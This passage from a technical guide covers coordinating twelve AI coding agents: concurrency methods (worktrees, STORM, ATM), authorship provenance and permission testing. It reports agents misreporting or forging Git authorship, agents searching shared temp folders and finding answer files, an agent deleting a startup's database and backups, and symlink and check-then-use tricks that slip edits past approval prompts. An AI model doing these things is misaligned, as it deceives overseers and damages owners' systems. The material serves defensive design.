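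Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits the result. The manager then merges the commit into the main branch. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again. The instructions also tell engineers not to commit changes to certain shared files, such as the ones that set up a Python package.

One of the benchmarks was Commit0-Lite, which contains 16 Python libraries with the bodies of their functions removed. Agents write the missing code, and the score is the average share of each library's tests that pass. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent scored 53.1. Four engineer agents scored 56.1 when they shared one directory and were told to stay out of each other's files, and 59.1 when they worked in worktrees.

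Worktrees mattered more on PaperBench, where agents write the code to reproduce a research paper and must decide the file structure themselves. Two engineers scored 63.3 in worktrees but 55.5 in a shared directory, which was below the single agent's 57.2. Instructions to avoid each other's work are evidently harder to follow when nobody knows in advance which files the project will have.

On Commit0-Lite, CAID cost about four times as much as one agent and took more than twice as long, even though its engineers worked in parallel. It also averaged 313 steps, compared with 85 for the single agent. The extra steps alone probably don't explain its higher score, because doubling a single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps brought little or no benefit.

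Scores on Commit0-Lite rose from two engineers to four but fell with eight. On a library called simpy, four engineers working in separate files passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager assigned different functions in the same file to several engineers, and separate worktrees only delayed the conflict until the merge. The pass rate was 44.3%.

### Version checks at each write

A system can instead let agents share files and reject any write based on outdated information. Database designers call this optimistic concurrency control, because it assumes that most writers won't clash and checks only when they write. Git applies the same principle to a whole branch when it rejects an outdated push.

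Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, apply the idea to individual files in a system called STORM. All the agents work in one directory, and a program between them and the files keeps a version number for each file. It also records every file that an agent has read, with the version it saw. If S is that record for one agent, the agent's write is valid only if:

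for every file g in S, version of g that the agent saw = current version of g

The rule covers every file the agent has read, as well as the one it wants to change. Suppose B2 has read version 7 of parser.c and version 3 of tokens.h, which defines the symbols the parser uses. B3 then saves its correction to line 10.

| Step | Action | parser.c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 reads parser.c and tokens.h | 7 | STORM records versions 7 and 3 |
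| 2 | B3 writes its correction to line 10 | 8 | Accepted |
| 3 | B2 tries to write its faster line 200 | 8 | Rejected, because B2 saw version 7 |
| 4 | B2 receives the current file and a list of what changed | 8 | STORM updates B2's record to version 8 |
| 5 | B2 adds its faster line 200 to the new text and writes again | 9 | Accepted, with both changes |

After a rejection, STORM briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent. Without this, two agents could keep invalidating each other's attempts.

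If B3 had changed tokens.h instead, STORM would still have rejected B2's write to parser.c. B2 would have received a list of the files that had changed since it read them, and could have checked whether its new code still worked with the current versions. This catches some changes that merge cleanly but break the code when combined. It misses others because B2 may depend on a file it never opened, or may misunderstand a file even when its copy is up to date.

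The rule can be very strict. If B2 has read 20 of the 200 files and another agent edits five at random before B2 writes, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is a file B2 has read. With eleven other agents doing the same, a rejection is almost certain. Frequent small writes leave less time for conflicting edits, and STORM's manager reduces the risk further by assigning separate files to each engineer.

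Liu and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in STORM. It controls the agents' editing tool but can't block changes made through shell commands, which it detects only afterwards. When two agents edit different functions in the same file, STORM rejects an edit unnecessarily, so a heavily used file becomes a bottleneck. In a shared directory, each agent's tests also run against the others' unfinished code. The engineers have instructions to report failures in other agents' files and not to fix them.

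### Conflicting results for worktrees

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with Geng and Neubig's worktree method on Commit0-Lite. The two studies' results for worktrees differ. The table shows the average score per library, with four engineers in each multi-agent system.

| Study and model | One agent | Shared directory with instructions | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | Not tested |
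| Liu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | Not reported | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | Not reported | 44.0 | 63.2 |

With Sonnet 4.6, STORM scored far above the alternatives. With the other two models, it beat worktrees but lost to a single agent. STORM beat the single agent with all three models when every test counted equally, which gives large libraries more weight. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, STORM scored 61.4 on that measure and the single agent scored 34.0. Much of the difference came from babel, a library with thousands of tests, where the pass rate rose from 3.6% to 74.2%.

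Teams of agents working in separate worktrees outperformed a single agent in Geng and Neubig's study but did worse than one in every comparison that Liu and colleagues reported. The studies used different models, and a team may have less room to improve on a stronger single agent. Each research group also found that its own system worked best, and neither result has been independently confirmed.

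Chance may explain part of the disagreement. In Geng and Neubig's study, two runs of CAID on one library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, depending largely on whether the manager assigned a crucial file to anyone. In the STORM study, the worktree system passed 5.8% of the tests for the pyjwt library, while STORM passed them all. That library accounts for almost 6 of the 18.7 points between the two systems with Sonnet 4.6. Gaps of two or three points, such as those between worktrees and a shared directory, are too small to show which is better.

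Version checks explain only part of STORM's lead over worktrees. STORM also required its engineers to write a short comment above each block they changed, giving their name and the purpose of the change. When Liu and colleagues removed this requirement, the score with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.5 to 70.9, which eliminated most of the lead over the 63.8 for worktrees. They report no test of worktrees with the same comments, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of checking versions from the benefit of sharing one directory.

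On PaperBench with Sonnet 4.6, STORM scored slightly higher than worktrees (74.1 versus 72.7). Worktrees did better on some papers whose parts divided cleanly into separate files.

STORM coped better than CAID with larger teams. Its score with Sonnet 4.6 rose from 71.3 with up to two engineers to 87.1 with up to eight, while its total cost rose from $199 to $429. CAID's score, by contrast, had fallen at eight. STORM's advantage over worktrees was also greatest on libraries whose files depended heavily on each other, where it scored 70.9 and worktrees scored 36.3. Liu and colleagues used rejected writes as one sign of this dependence, so the grouping partly reflects what happened during the runs.

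The studies give some reason to prefer version checks for closely connected code. But a single agent was often cheaper than a team and sometimes better, so a team may not be worth its cost on every project.

### Admission before writing

Version checks treat a whole file as one unit and detect a clash only when the second agent tries to write. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) describes a system that checks for clashes between smaller pieces of code before any agent writes to the shared files.

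An agent first submits a write intent, which states what it wants to change and what that change depends on. A program called the broker compares the intent with those already in progress. If the broker admits the change, another program, the steward, writes it to the shared files. The agents never write to those files themselves, so the steward's role resembles the gatekeeper's.

The broker's basic unit is an "atom", such as one function, one class method or one record in a data file. A separate adapter for each programming language or file format finds the atoms. The broker then compares two intents in roughly this order:

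1. If both change the same atom, it blocks the second from being written directly.
2. If both touch the same shared resource, such as a register of modules or a generated file, it blocks the second or puts it in a queue.
3. If one changes an atom that the other reads, it makes them take turns.
4. If they change different files and have passed the earlier checks, it lets them proceed in parallel.
5. If they change separate parts of one file, it sends both to a program that combines them by fixed rules, and the steward writes the result.
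6. If the adapter has not mapped part of the file, the broker creates temporary atoms, for example from the function surrounding each change, and compares those. If it still can't separate the changes, it refuses to write the second one directly.

Suppose B2 wants to change the function parse_body in parser.c, and A3 wants to change parse_header in the same file. The broker can combine the two changes, whereas STORM would reject the later one. But if B2's intent lists parse_header among the functions B2 reads, the two agents have to take turns, even though they edit different lines.

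When the broker refuses a change, it keeps the intent, any patch that came with it and the reason for the refusal. The system can then queue the change, send it for review or apply it to a newer version. Keeping the patch matters because an agent would need more model time to write it again.

Just before writing, the steward also checks whether the target has changed since admission. It compares the target's current hash with the one computed at admission and does not apply the patch if they differ. When the adapter and tests can't provide enough evidence for a decision, the system falls back on locking the whole file.

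Huang lists five things that this version does not guarantee:

- It does not coordinate agents that work on different machines, in separate clones or on different pull-request branches. Git and code review still have to do that.
- It can't reliably recognize that code in two languages belongs together, such as a TypeScript client and the Python server it calls.
- It does not yet pass information about active intents along every route, so some clashes come to light only when the steward is about to write.
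- It has no proof that every intent will eventually get through, so an agent could wait indefinitely.
- It needs stronger ways to update its identifiers and to check that adapters are trustworthy.

Admission also doesn't mean that two changes will work together. The broker can check only the dependencies that an agent declared or an adapter found. If C1 doesn't declare that its error messages rely on the parser's line numbers, and the adapter doesn't find this dependency, the broker may admit both C1's change and A3's.

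The evidence for ATM is thinner than for CAID or STORM. Huang designed 12 test scenarios for the broker's decisions but had archived runs for only three. A later benchmark has 20 scenarios. In a three-week trial on an outside project, agents attempted 37 tasks under ATM with no unrecoverable admission errors, but the trial did not test simultaneous edits to one file. In a separate demonstration, two agents tried to change the same file, and the broker applied one change and queued the other. Huang claims only that the approach is feasible and reports no direct comparison with STORM or similar systems.

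### Matching the method to the work

| Pattern of work | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent tasks | Claims on tasks | Cheap, and agents rarely meet |
| Long tasks in mostly separate files | Isolation, then merging | Unfinished code disturbs nobody |
| Frequent small edits to connected files | Version checks | Agents learn about changes while they can still adapt |
| Many edits to different parts of a few busy files | Admission before writing | Whole-file checks would reject too much |
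| Files that Git can't merge, such as images | File locks | Two versions can't be combined afterwards |
| One problem that blocks everyone | One agent, until someone can divide the problem | More agents only repeat the work |

The twelve agents need more than one of these methods. Lineages A, B and C already work in separate repositories, and the gatekeeper merges and tests their submissions, so isolation is the natural choice between lineages. STORM would require them all to write in one directory, which would remove their private areas. ATM does not coordinate separate clones, so it could not replace the gatekeeper's merge.

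Within lineage B, version checks suit the directory that all four agents edit. The agents would have to make every change there through a program that performs the check, because a shell command could bypass the check. The simplest way to ensure this is to let only that program's account write to the directory.

Claims are worth adding in both cases because they can stop two agents from doing the same work, which a merge or version check would reveal only afterwards. A claim can be one line in a list that every lineage can read, with an expiry time in case its agent stops. Claims don't need to be enforced, because the other methods still protect the files if an agent ignores one.

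The owner can also reduce overlaps by changing how the files are organized. If six agents each have to add a line to one list of modules, 15 pairs of agents edit the same file. If the build script instead assembles the list from a folder with one small file per module, no two agents have to edit the same file to add their modules.

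## Recording who wrote each piece of code

Once the gatekeeper has merged work from several agents, one file can contain lines from all three lineages. If a line is faulty, the owner needs to know which agent wrote it, what that agent was working from, and where else that code has gone. Provenance is the record of these facts. The system has to collect most of it while the agents work, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

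### What a useful record holds

This could be the record for B2's faster parser:

| Field | Example | Who can fill it in reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | B2 | The server, from the account |
| Lineage | B | The server, from the account's group |
| Model version | The exact identifier of the model that ran | The harness |
| Human owner | The person who assigned the task | The program that hands out tasks |
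| Task | Speed up the parser | The program that hands out tasks |
| Parent versions | The commits that B2 started from | Git |
| Material read | parser.c, tokens.h, B's notes | The harness, though it may miss shell commands |
| Checks passed | The version of the tests, and the result | The gatekeeper |
| Publishing identity | The gatekeeper's account | The server |

An agent can misreport its own work, by mistake or on purpose, so other programs should fill in as many fields as possible. The record should include the version of the tests, so the owner can tell which work to test again after adding a stricter test. Recording parent versions is useful for research as well as repairs. Qu and colleagues could measure how often CORAL's agents built on each other's commits only because the system recorded an author and a parent for every attempt.

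Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for part of this record. For each range of lines, it can record the model, a link to the conversation that produced the code, and the type of contributor (human, AI, mixed or unknown). It has no separate fields for lineage, task, human owner or checks, though a tool can add them as extra metadata. The model field is optional, so a valid record may not identify which model wrote the code.

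### Why Git's author field is only a claim

Since Git accepts any author name, B2 could use this command to record A3 as the author:

```
git -c user.name="A3" -c user.email="a3@project.example" commit -m "Fix parser"
```

Ordinary settings can also put the wrong name on a commit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the formal proof code. Only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) named an agent. The early agents ran in developers' terminals and used the developers' Git credentials, so their commits appeared under human names.

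Code that people wrote can also be credited to an agent. In April 2026 Microsoft changed a default in VS Code, and the editor began naming Copilot as co-author of commits that people had written without it. Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed, It's FOSS reported. Names can also be ambiguous. For *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of agents in commits cited by security advisories, and had to exclude 29 of the 498 advisories they found because people's names had matched the search.

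When a commit has no label showing who wrote it, its content is a poor guide to whether an agent did. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the agents' signatures and tested whether programs could recognize the agents' work. Agents had made about 6% of the recent commits. Only about a third of the commits that the best detector flagged in the full test set had originally carried an agent's signature. Some of the rest may have been unlabelled agent work, because the study counted any commit without a known agent signature as human.

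The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the main detector did little better than chance at recognizing Claude Code. These detectors only separated agents from humans, and telling B2 from B3 would probably be harder, especially if both run the same model.

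### What logins, signatures and server logs prove

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author name | What someone typed or a setting supplied | Whether that agent had any part in the commit |
| Separate login for each agent | Which account sent the commit | Who wrote it, and whether someone else used the login |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed this exact commit | Where the code came from, and whether it is sound |
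| Server-side log | Which account sent which commit, and when | What happened before the push, and whether anyone altered the log |

B2 signs a commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers the files, parent commits, message and author name, so changing any of them makes it invalid. But B2 can sign a commit containing a function it copied from A3, and the signature will still be valid.

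The signing key also needs protection. If it is stored in a file that B2 can read, every program B2 starts can read it too. A separate signing program can hold the key and sign on request without exposing the key to B2. Programs that B2 starts might still be able to request signatures.

GitHub marks its coding agent's signed commits as "Verified" to indicate that the agent made them and that nobody has changed them since. All of these commits list Copilot as their author, so the author field doesn't identify which session produced a commit. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a link in each commit message to the full log of that session.

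A server-side log records events, such as the time of a push, that the agent can't falsify. It should be kept in a ledger that agents can't write to, like the one in TLA-Verus. The gatekeeper can then compare the login, the signing key and the author name. If A3 submits a branch that contains B2's commits, A3's login won't match the author name, but the signatures on the commits can show that B2's key was used to sign them.

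### Where ordinary history fails

`git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line of a file. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes SZZ, a method that looks for the commit that introduced a bug by running `git blame` on the lines the bug fix changed. The method can give the wrong answer in several common situations.

If B3 runs a formatter that re-indents every line in the project, B3 becomes the last author of all 200 files. Git can skip chosen commits when it assigns lines to authors, but this works well only if the formatting has its own commit, because skipping a commit that also changes code can hide a real edit. It is simpler to require every agent to format its code before submitting it.

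Squashing combines several commits into one. If B2 and B3 both worked on a branch, the squashed commit has only one author field, and their original signatures don't apply to it. The gatekeeper should verify the signatures before squashing, name both agents in the new commit message and keep the original commits in an archive. Cursor leaves the handling of merges and rewritten history to each tool. The open-source tool agentdiff gives each record its own ID so that the record can survive such changes, but something still has to link the new commit to the old record.

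Copies between private areas are harder to trace. If A3 is allowed to read B's work and pastes a function from it into /lineage/A, Git records A3 as the author. `git blame -C` looks for lines copied from other files, but only within the same repository, and each lineage has its own repository.

Ideas leave even less evidence. A3 might read in B's notes that a lookup table is faster than a chain of comparisons, and then write a new parser that uses a lookup table. The two parsers may not have a line in common.

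Git also omits mistakes that an agent corrects before committing. Only the full session log can show them. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), a team linked logs to its development tasks and found that AI-written summaries sometimes obscured how the agent had made its decisions.

### Content hashes and "derived from" fields

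A content hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. The gatekeeper can compute one for every function in /shared and search the private areas for matches. This finds exact copies, but changing a single character produces a different hash. Removing spaces and standardizing variable names before hashing helps catch copies with small edits, but it also produces false matches because agents often write the same short function independently. A match also doesn't show who copied from whom.

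The example in *Agent Trace* uses a hash of eight hexadecimal digits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. Among 10,000 different pieces of code, the chance that at least two share a hash by accident is about 1%. Creating a match deliberately is also fairly easy with this type of hash. A longer cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, avoids both problems with little overhead.

Matching can also find code from outside the project. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) describes a session log that highlights generated code matching a public repository and links to the original. The feature doesn't block the code.

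An explicit field covers more cases:

```
Derived-from: /shared/text_util.c, version 5
```

This can describe a borrowed idea as well as a copy, and it shows who borrowed from whom and which version they used. But it depends on the agent to fill it in. The gatekeeper could compare it with the harness's log of files the agent opened and ask about any omissions. Fetching a repository shouldn't count as reading it, or every agent would appear to have read all 200 files.

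| Case | git blame | Content hash | "Derived from" field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter changes every line | Works if it can skip the formatting | Works if it ignores formatting | Unaffected |
| Squashed commits | Shows one author | Can match code in the archived originals | Works if the gatekeeper copies it over |
| Exact copy in another lineage | Shows the copier | Finds it | Works if the agent filled it in |
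| Heavily edited copy | Shows the copier | Misses it | Works if the agent filled it in |
| New code based on an idea | Shows the new code's author | Misses it | Works if the agent filled it in |

### EvoGit's version graph

In *EvoGit* (Huang, Cheng and Tan, 2025), agents coordinated only through Git's history. They had no long-term memory and sent each other no messages. Each worked on its own branch, and every accepted version became a commit linked to the versions it came from.

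An agent could produce a new version by making a small edit or by merging two existing versions. If the two versions conflicted, the system resolved the conflict at random. A language model then compared the result with the version or versions it came from, using the changes and the output of tools such as compilers. The system added the new version to the graph if the model judged it an improvement, and discarded it otherwise. The system stored the results of checks and the agents' identifiers in Git notes, which attach information to a commit without changing it.

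Huang and colleagues ran 16 agents for up to 120 iterations on each of two tasks: building a promotional website and building a program that uses a language model to write solvers for a packing problem. A person set up each project and gave brief feedback every 10 or 20 iterations, but wrote no code after the start. Both tasks produced working software, and anyone can inspect the full repositories.

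The experiment had no comparison group and used no standard benchmark or numerical measure of quality. It shows that 16 agents can build software while leaving a family tree of accepted versions, but not that the tree improved the software or helped anyone find a fault.

The tree also has gaps as a record of authorship. It leaves out rejected proposals, and it shows two parents for a merged version even if the random choices discarded everything new in one of them. Changing a commit changes its ID, but Git stores notes separately, so someone with write access can edit an agent's identifier in a note without changing the commit's ID. A normal clone doesn't include the notes. Agent identities should therefore be recorded in the commit or in the protected ledger.

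### Naming both the human and the agent

If a record names only B2, it leaves out the person who assigned the work. If it names only that person, nobody can tell which agent to suspend. Moreira and Sweet (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, include both in a template for wikis that people and agents maintain together. Every entry in the wiki's log starts with a line such as:

```
by: A. Smith via claude-code
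```

Recording both the person and the agent distinguishes one person using two agents from two people using the same kind of agent. Each log entry has its own commit, so `git blame` can trace entries separately. However, the person's name comes from Git's settings, so it is unverified unless a login or signature supports it.

The template is meant to support several kinds of agents in one wiki, but Moreira and Sweet describe that case as a design report. Claude Code was writing entries, but the team was still integrating Cursor and had no live results from the two working together. In the twelve-agent example, the line would have to name B2 because "claude-code" would be too general.

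A two-person project gives better evidence that detailed records are useful. Two experiments had each reported answers to all 20 questions. One researcher could check these without repeating the experiments, thanks more to the individual answers saved in the wiki than to the recorded names. Only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other had evidence behind them. After the researcher corrected the program, new runs produced 18 supported answers in each experiment.

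### How projects label agents' commits today

Coding agents have no common standard for labelling the code they write. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), agents that identify themselves usually appear as co-authors, with the user as the main author. Some tools instead add a suffix to the author's name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 355 developers whose names carried a suffix for the coding tool Aider, across 25,215 commits. These labels are often optional. Horikawa and colleagues point out that users can replace Claude Code's label with any text and turn Cursor's off.

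GitHub reverses the usual order for its own agent. Copilot is the author, and the person who started the task is the co-author.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally certify that a contribution meets the project's terms. That person must also review the code and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line used to name the agent and model version. In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the details gave companies free advertising and added little useful information.

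That may be reasonable for the kernel, where a human answers for each contribution. The owner of twelve agents has more use for the model version, for example to find all the code that a version with a known weakness wrote. A private ledger can record the version without advertising anyone's product.

### Recalling a faulty helper

Suppose /shared/text_util.c contains a helper function, written by B2, that removes spaces from the end of each line. Since version 5, it has also deleted the last character of any file that doesn't end with a line break. The owner has to check nine components:

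| Component | Author | Connection to the helper | Affected? | How the owner finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text_util | B2 | Contains it | Yes | The fault report |
| Parser | B2 | Calls it | Yes | Recorded dependency |
| Configuration reader | A1 | Calls it | Yes | Recorded dependency |
| Error reporter | C1 | Uses the parser | Yes | Through the parser |
| Importer | C2 | Has a recorded copy of version 5 | Yes | "Derived from" field |
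| Report writer | C3 | Uses the importer | Yes | Through the importer |
| Cache | B3 | Calls another function in text_util | No | Recorded dependency, then inspection |
| Lexer | A3 | Has an unrecorded copy of version 5 | Yes | Content hash |
| Highlighter | A4 | Uses the lexer | Yes | Through the lexer |

The owner can work through the recall in five steps:

1. Write a test that reproduces the fault and run it on older versions of the helper. Version 5 is the first to fail, so copies of version 4 are safe.
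2. Follow the recorded links from text_util. They lead to the parser, configuration reader, importer and cache, and from there to the error reporter and report writer.
3. Check which function each component uses. This clears the cache and leaves six affected components, including text_util itself.
4. Have the gatekeeper search every private area for the helper's content hash. The search finds the copy in A3's lexer, which leads to the highlighter.
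5. Run a test on every component with a file that has no final line break. This could reveal a copy that A3 had edited too heavily for the hash to match.

The recorded links alone would have missed two of the eight affected components. Correcting text_util also corrects the parser and configuration reader once the gatekeeper rebuilds them. The importer and lexer must be corrected separately because each has its own copy. Deleting the original would not fix those copies, and in the EVOMAL experiments, deleting the original did not always stop harmful code from spreading. The owner should also add the missing "derived from" entry to the lexer so the next recall can find it directly.

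### Should authorship affect trust?

An agent's history can justify extra checks. For example, if A3 has repeatedly copied code without recording that it did so, the owner has good reason to review its next submission more closely.

Relaxing checks for an agent with a good record is harder to justify. B2's next change might contain code copied from elsewhere, and the model behind the name B2 can change. A label is also weak evidence of quality. Segal and colleagues found no clear difference in how long GitHub took to review advisories linked to agents and other advisories published in the same months, but review time doesn't measure whether the fixes were good.

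Treating labelled work more harshly, for example by always making agents' commits wait longer for review, also gives people a reason to remove the labels. The owner can then no longer trace the code. The server can prevent this for the twelve agents by taking each agent's identity from its login, but a public project usually has to rely on what contributors disclose.

Authorship matters when choosing a reviewer. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* treats the person directing an agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote. The project's quality rules require someone other than the author to verify the work, so the person who directed the agent can't approve it.

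The gatekeeper should therefore run the same tests on every submission, whoever wrote it. It can use the author's identity to add a check or rule out a reviewer, but should never use it to exempt a change from testing.

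## Testing the permissions and recovering from failures

The gatekeeper tests the agents' code, but the permissions need tests too. A wrong mode or a forgotten group membership causes no error as long as every agent stays in its own area, so the owner may discover it only after an agent has deleted something.

### Turning the access matrix into tests

Each cell of the access matrix implies which operations should succeed and which should fail, and a script can try them all. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* describes this method for web services. The owner keeps the matrix in a file that both people and programs can read. The test program reads the file, tries every operation with each role's credentials and reports any result that differs from the matrix.

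On the twelve agents' machine, root can start each test under the agent's real account:

```
sudo -u b2 cat /lineage/B/probe.txt    # should succeed
sudo -u a3 cat /lineage/B/probe.txt    # should fail
```

If probe.txt doesn't exist, the second command fails for the wrong reason and the test appears to pass. The script should create a new probe file before each test, look for a "permission denied" error, and confirm afterwards that a forbidden write left the file unchanged. OWASP's example similarly defines one response for allowed access and another for denied access, and counts anything else as an error.

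The example has 14 accounts besides root (twelve agents, the gatekeeper and the test account) and six directories, including /hidden. In each directory, every account tries to read, create, append, modify, delete and grant, where "grant" means changing the directory's mode. That makes 14 × 6 × 6 = 504 tests. Each account also tries to publish, which adds 14 more. If lineages may read each other's work only after publication, the expected results are:

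| Tests | Number | Should succeed | Should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve agents, file operations | 432 | 84 | 348 |
| Gatekeeper, file operations | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| Test account, file operations | 36 | 2 | 34 |
| All accounts, publishing | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 518 | 108 | 410 |

About four-fifths of the tests check that something fails. Agents rarely test these cases during ordinary work because they have little reason to try them.

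The first run should report at least one mismatch, because the gatekeeper can change the mode of /shared. The owner can record this as a known exception. If the expected results were generated from the current file modes, the test would compare the modes with themselves and miss the mismatch.

The Git repositories also need tests. If each of the 14 accounts tries to fetch from and push to the main repository and the three lineage repositories, that adds 14 × 4 × 2 = 112 tests, for a total of 630. A few more tests should cover forced pushes, changes to protected paths and pushes to another lineage's branch.

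The script should run twice, first with the accounts alone and then inside the view that the harness gives each agent. The first run is needed because a private mount can hide /lineage/B from A3 even if the directory's mode is wrong. The second run should use both the harness's editing tool and shell commands, since a rule may cover only one of them, as in OpenCode's plan mode.

According to OWASP, most authorization problems arise when someone adds or changes a feature without working out how it affects permissions. The owner should therefore repeat the tests after every change to an account, group, mount, hook or harness, and after system upgrades. Adding a new agent, A5, would require 37 more file and publishing tests and 8 more Git tests.

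### Places that designs forget

The matrix covers only the directories that its author thought of. This command lists everything else that A3 can write to:

```
sudo -u a3 find / -path /proc -prune -o -writable ! -type l -print
```

The owner should be able to explain every line of the output. These places often cause trouble:

| Place | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary folders, such as /tmp, /var/tmp and /dev/shm | Agents find each other's files, or the answers to tests | A private folder for each agent |
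| Build caches | A3's build reuses a file that B2 compiled from faulty code | One cache per lineage, and a separate one for the gatekeeper |
| Package stores | One agent replaces a library that all twelve use | A read-only store, with installations by the owner |
| Logs | A session log contains a token or a private file | Agents can add entries but not read the log |
| Backups | A copy of /lineage/B is open to everyone, or an agent deletes it | A separate account and disk that agents can't reach |

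An audit of 2,205 agent runs shows how easily researchers can overlook a temporary folder. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could find the files that a bug fix would change. The researchers gave each run a repository with only one commit to keep the agents from looking up the real fix. For most systems, they also added a guard that blocked Git, most network access and other files in the user's home directory.

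For some of the systems, the guard still allowed access to the shared temporary directory. In 44 runs, agents' code searched it, usually because the agents had guessed that the repository was there. In 4 of these, the search results included files from the researchers' analysis tools that listed the correct answers. The researchers repeated the affected runs. Leaving those runs out changed the pooled accuracy scores by less than 0.001, so the leak did not affect the study's conclusions.

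A stricter guard gave each run a private temporary directory and refused access to the shared ones. Agents tried to use a shared directory in 52 runs under this guard, and it refused every attempt. Each agent received an error and carried on with its task. The two guards mostly covered different systems, so comparing their counts doesn't show whether agents tried more or less often under the stricter one.

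Both guards checked only the paths that an agent's code passed to Python or to a program. They couldn't check which files a program opened after it started, and the logs couldn't record them. Giving each agent its own account and a private mount for /tmp closes this gap, because the kernel checks every file that a program opens.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a coding agent at the startup PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent had a token with broad permissions. The provider later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

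### When the approved path is not the file written

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file. A program that opens the link normally opens that file instead. If a person approves an edit to settings.json, but settings.json is a link to a login file elsewhere on the computer, the edit changes the login file.

*GhostApproval*, a report published by the security company Wiz on July 8, 2026, describes this problem in six coding assistants. The researchers built a repository with a link that looked like a settings file but pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, and they included instructions for the agent to edit the supposed settings file. The table shows what they found and how each vendor had responded by the publication date.

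| Assistant | What Wiz observed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | It wrote the file first and then offered an undo button | Fixed |
| Claude Code | The prompt named only the link, though the agent had noted the real target in its reasoning | Rejected the report; current versions show a warning |
| Augment | It read and wrote files through links without asking | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
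| Cursor | The proposed edit showed only the link's path | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | The prompt showed only the link's path | Fixed |
| Windsurf | It wrote the file before the accept and reject buttons appeared | Acknowledged, no fix yet |

Anthropic objected that the case was outside Claude Code's threat model, because the user had chosen to trust the directory at the start of the session and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file. Anthropic later added that its warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, and its report doesn't explain the discrepancy.

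Anthropic's argument is more persuasive for one person opening one project than for a team of agents. When twelve agents write to a repository, its contents keep changing after the owner decides to trust it, so the decision can't account for a link that B2 creates an hour later.

The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. It noted that another company, Adversa AI, had published the same kind of flaw in May. The technique changes files outside the project, so `git status` doesn't list them.

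Separate accounts prevent much of the damage that links could cause. If B2 tries to write to a test in /system through a link, the kernel checks B2's permissions on the test itself and refuses the write. Links are more dangerous when a program with more rights than the agent follows them. For example, B2 could submit a link called notes.txt that points to the answers in /hidden. The gatekeeper can read /hidden, so if it follows the link while copying the submission, it may publish the answers.

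The gatekeeper should therefore reject links that lead outside the submission. Git records links as a special file type, so a script can find them all before opening any files. For tools that ask a person for approval, Wiz recommends showing the real destination, warning if it is outside the project, and writing nothing until the person agrees.

### The gap between checking and using a permission

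Showing the real destination doesn't help if the destination changes after the check. B2 could point a link at a harmless file, wait for the gatekeeper to check it, and redirect the link before the gatekeeper writes. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can also happen without an attacker, for example if the owner withdraws an approval while an agent is still preparing the change.

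*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 5 of them, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as a script or the target of a link. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent did. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are.

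Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authorization at commit, which here means when a change takes effect, not a Git commit. The service applies the change only if one complete justification is valid at that moment. The approval must still be in force and cover this exact change, the facts behind it must still be true, and any steps it depends on must be finished.

A single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose the owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a file, then gives approval 4 for version 8 but withdraws it. A program that checks each condition separately might find that approval 3 is in force and that approval 4 matches version 8. It would then allow a change that no valid approval covers.

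In a test with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized changes, checking again shortly before the write was much weaker than checking in the same step as the write:

| Check | Authorized changes applied | Unauthorized changes applied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Second check shortly before the write | 12 | 9 |
| Full check in the same step as the write | 12 | 0 |

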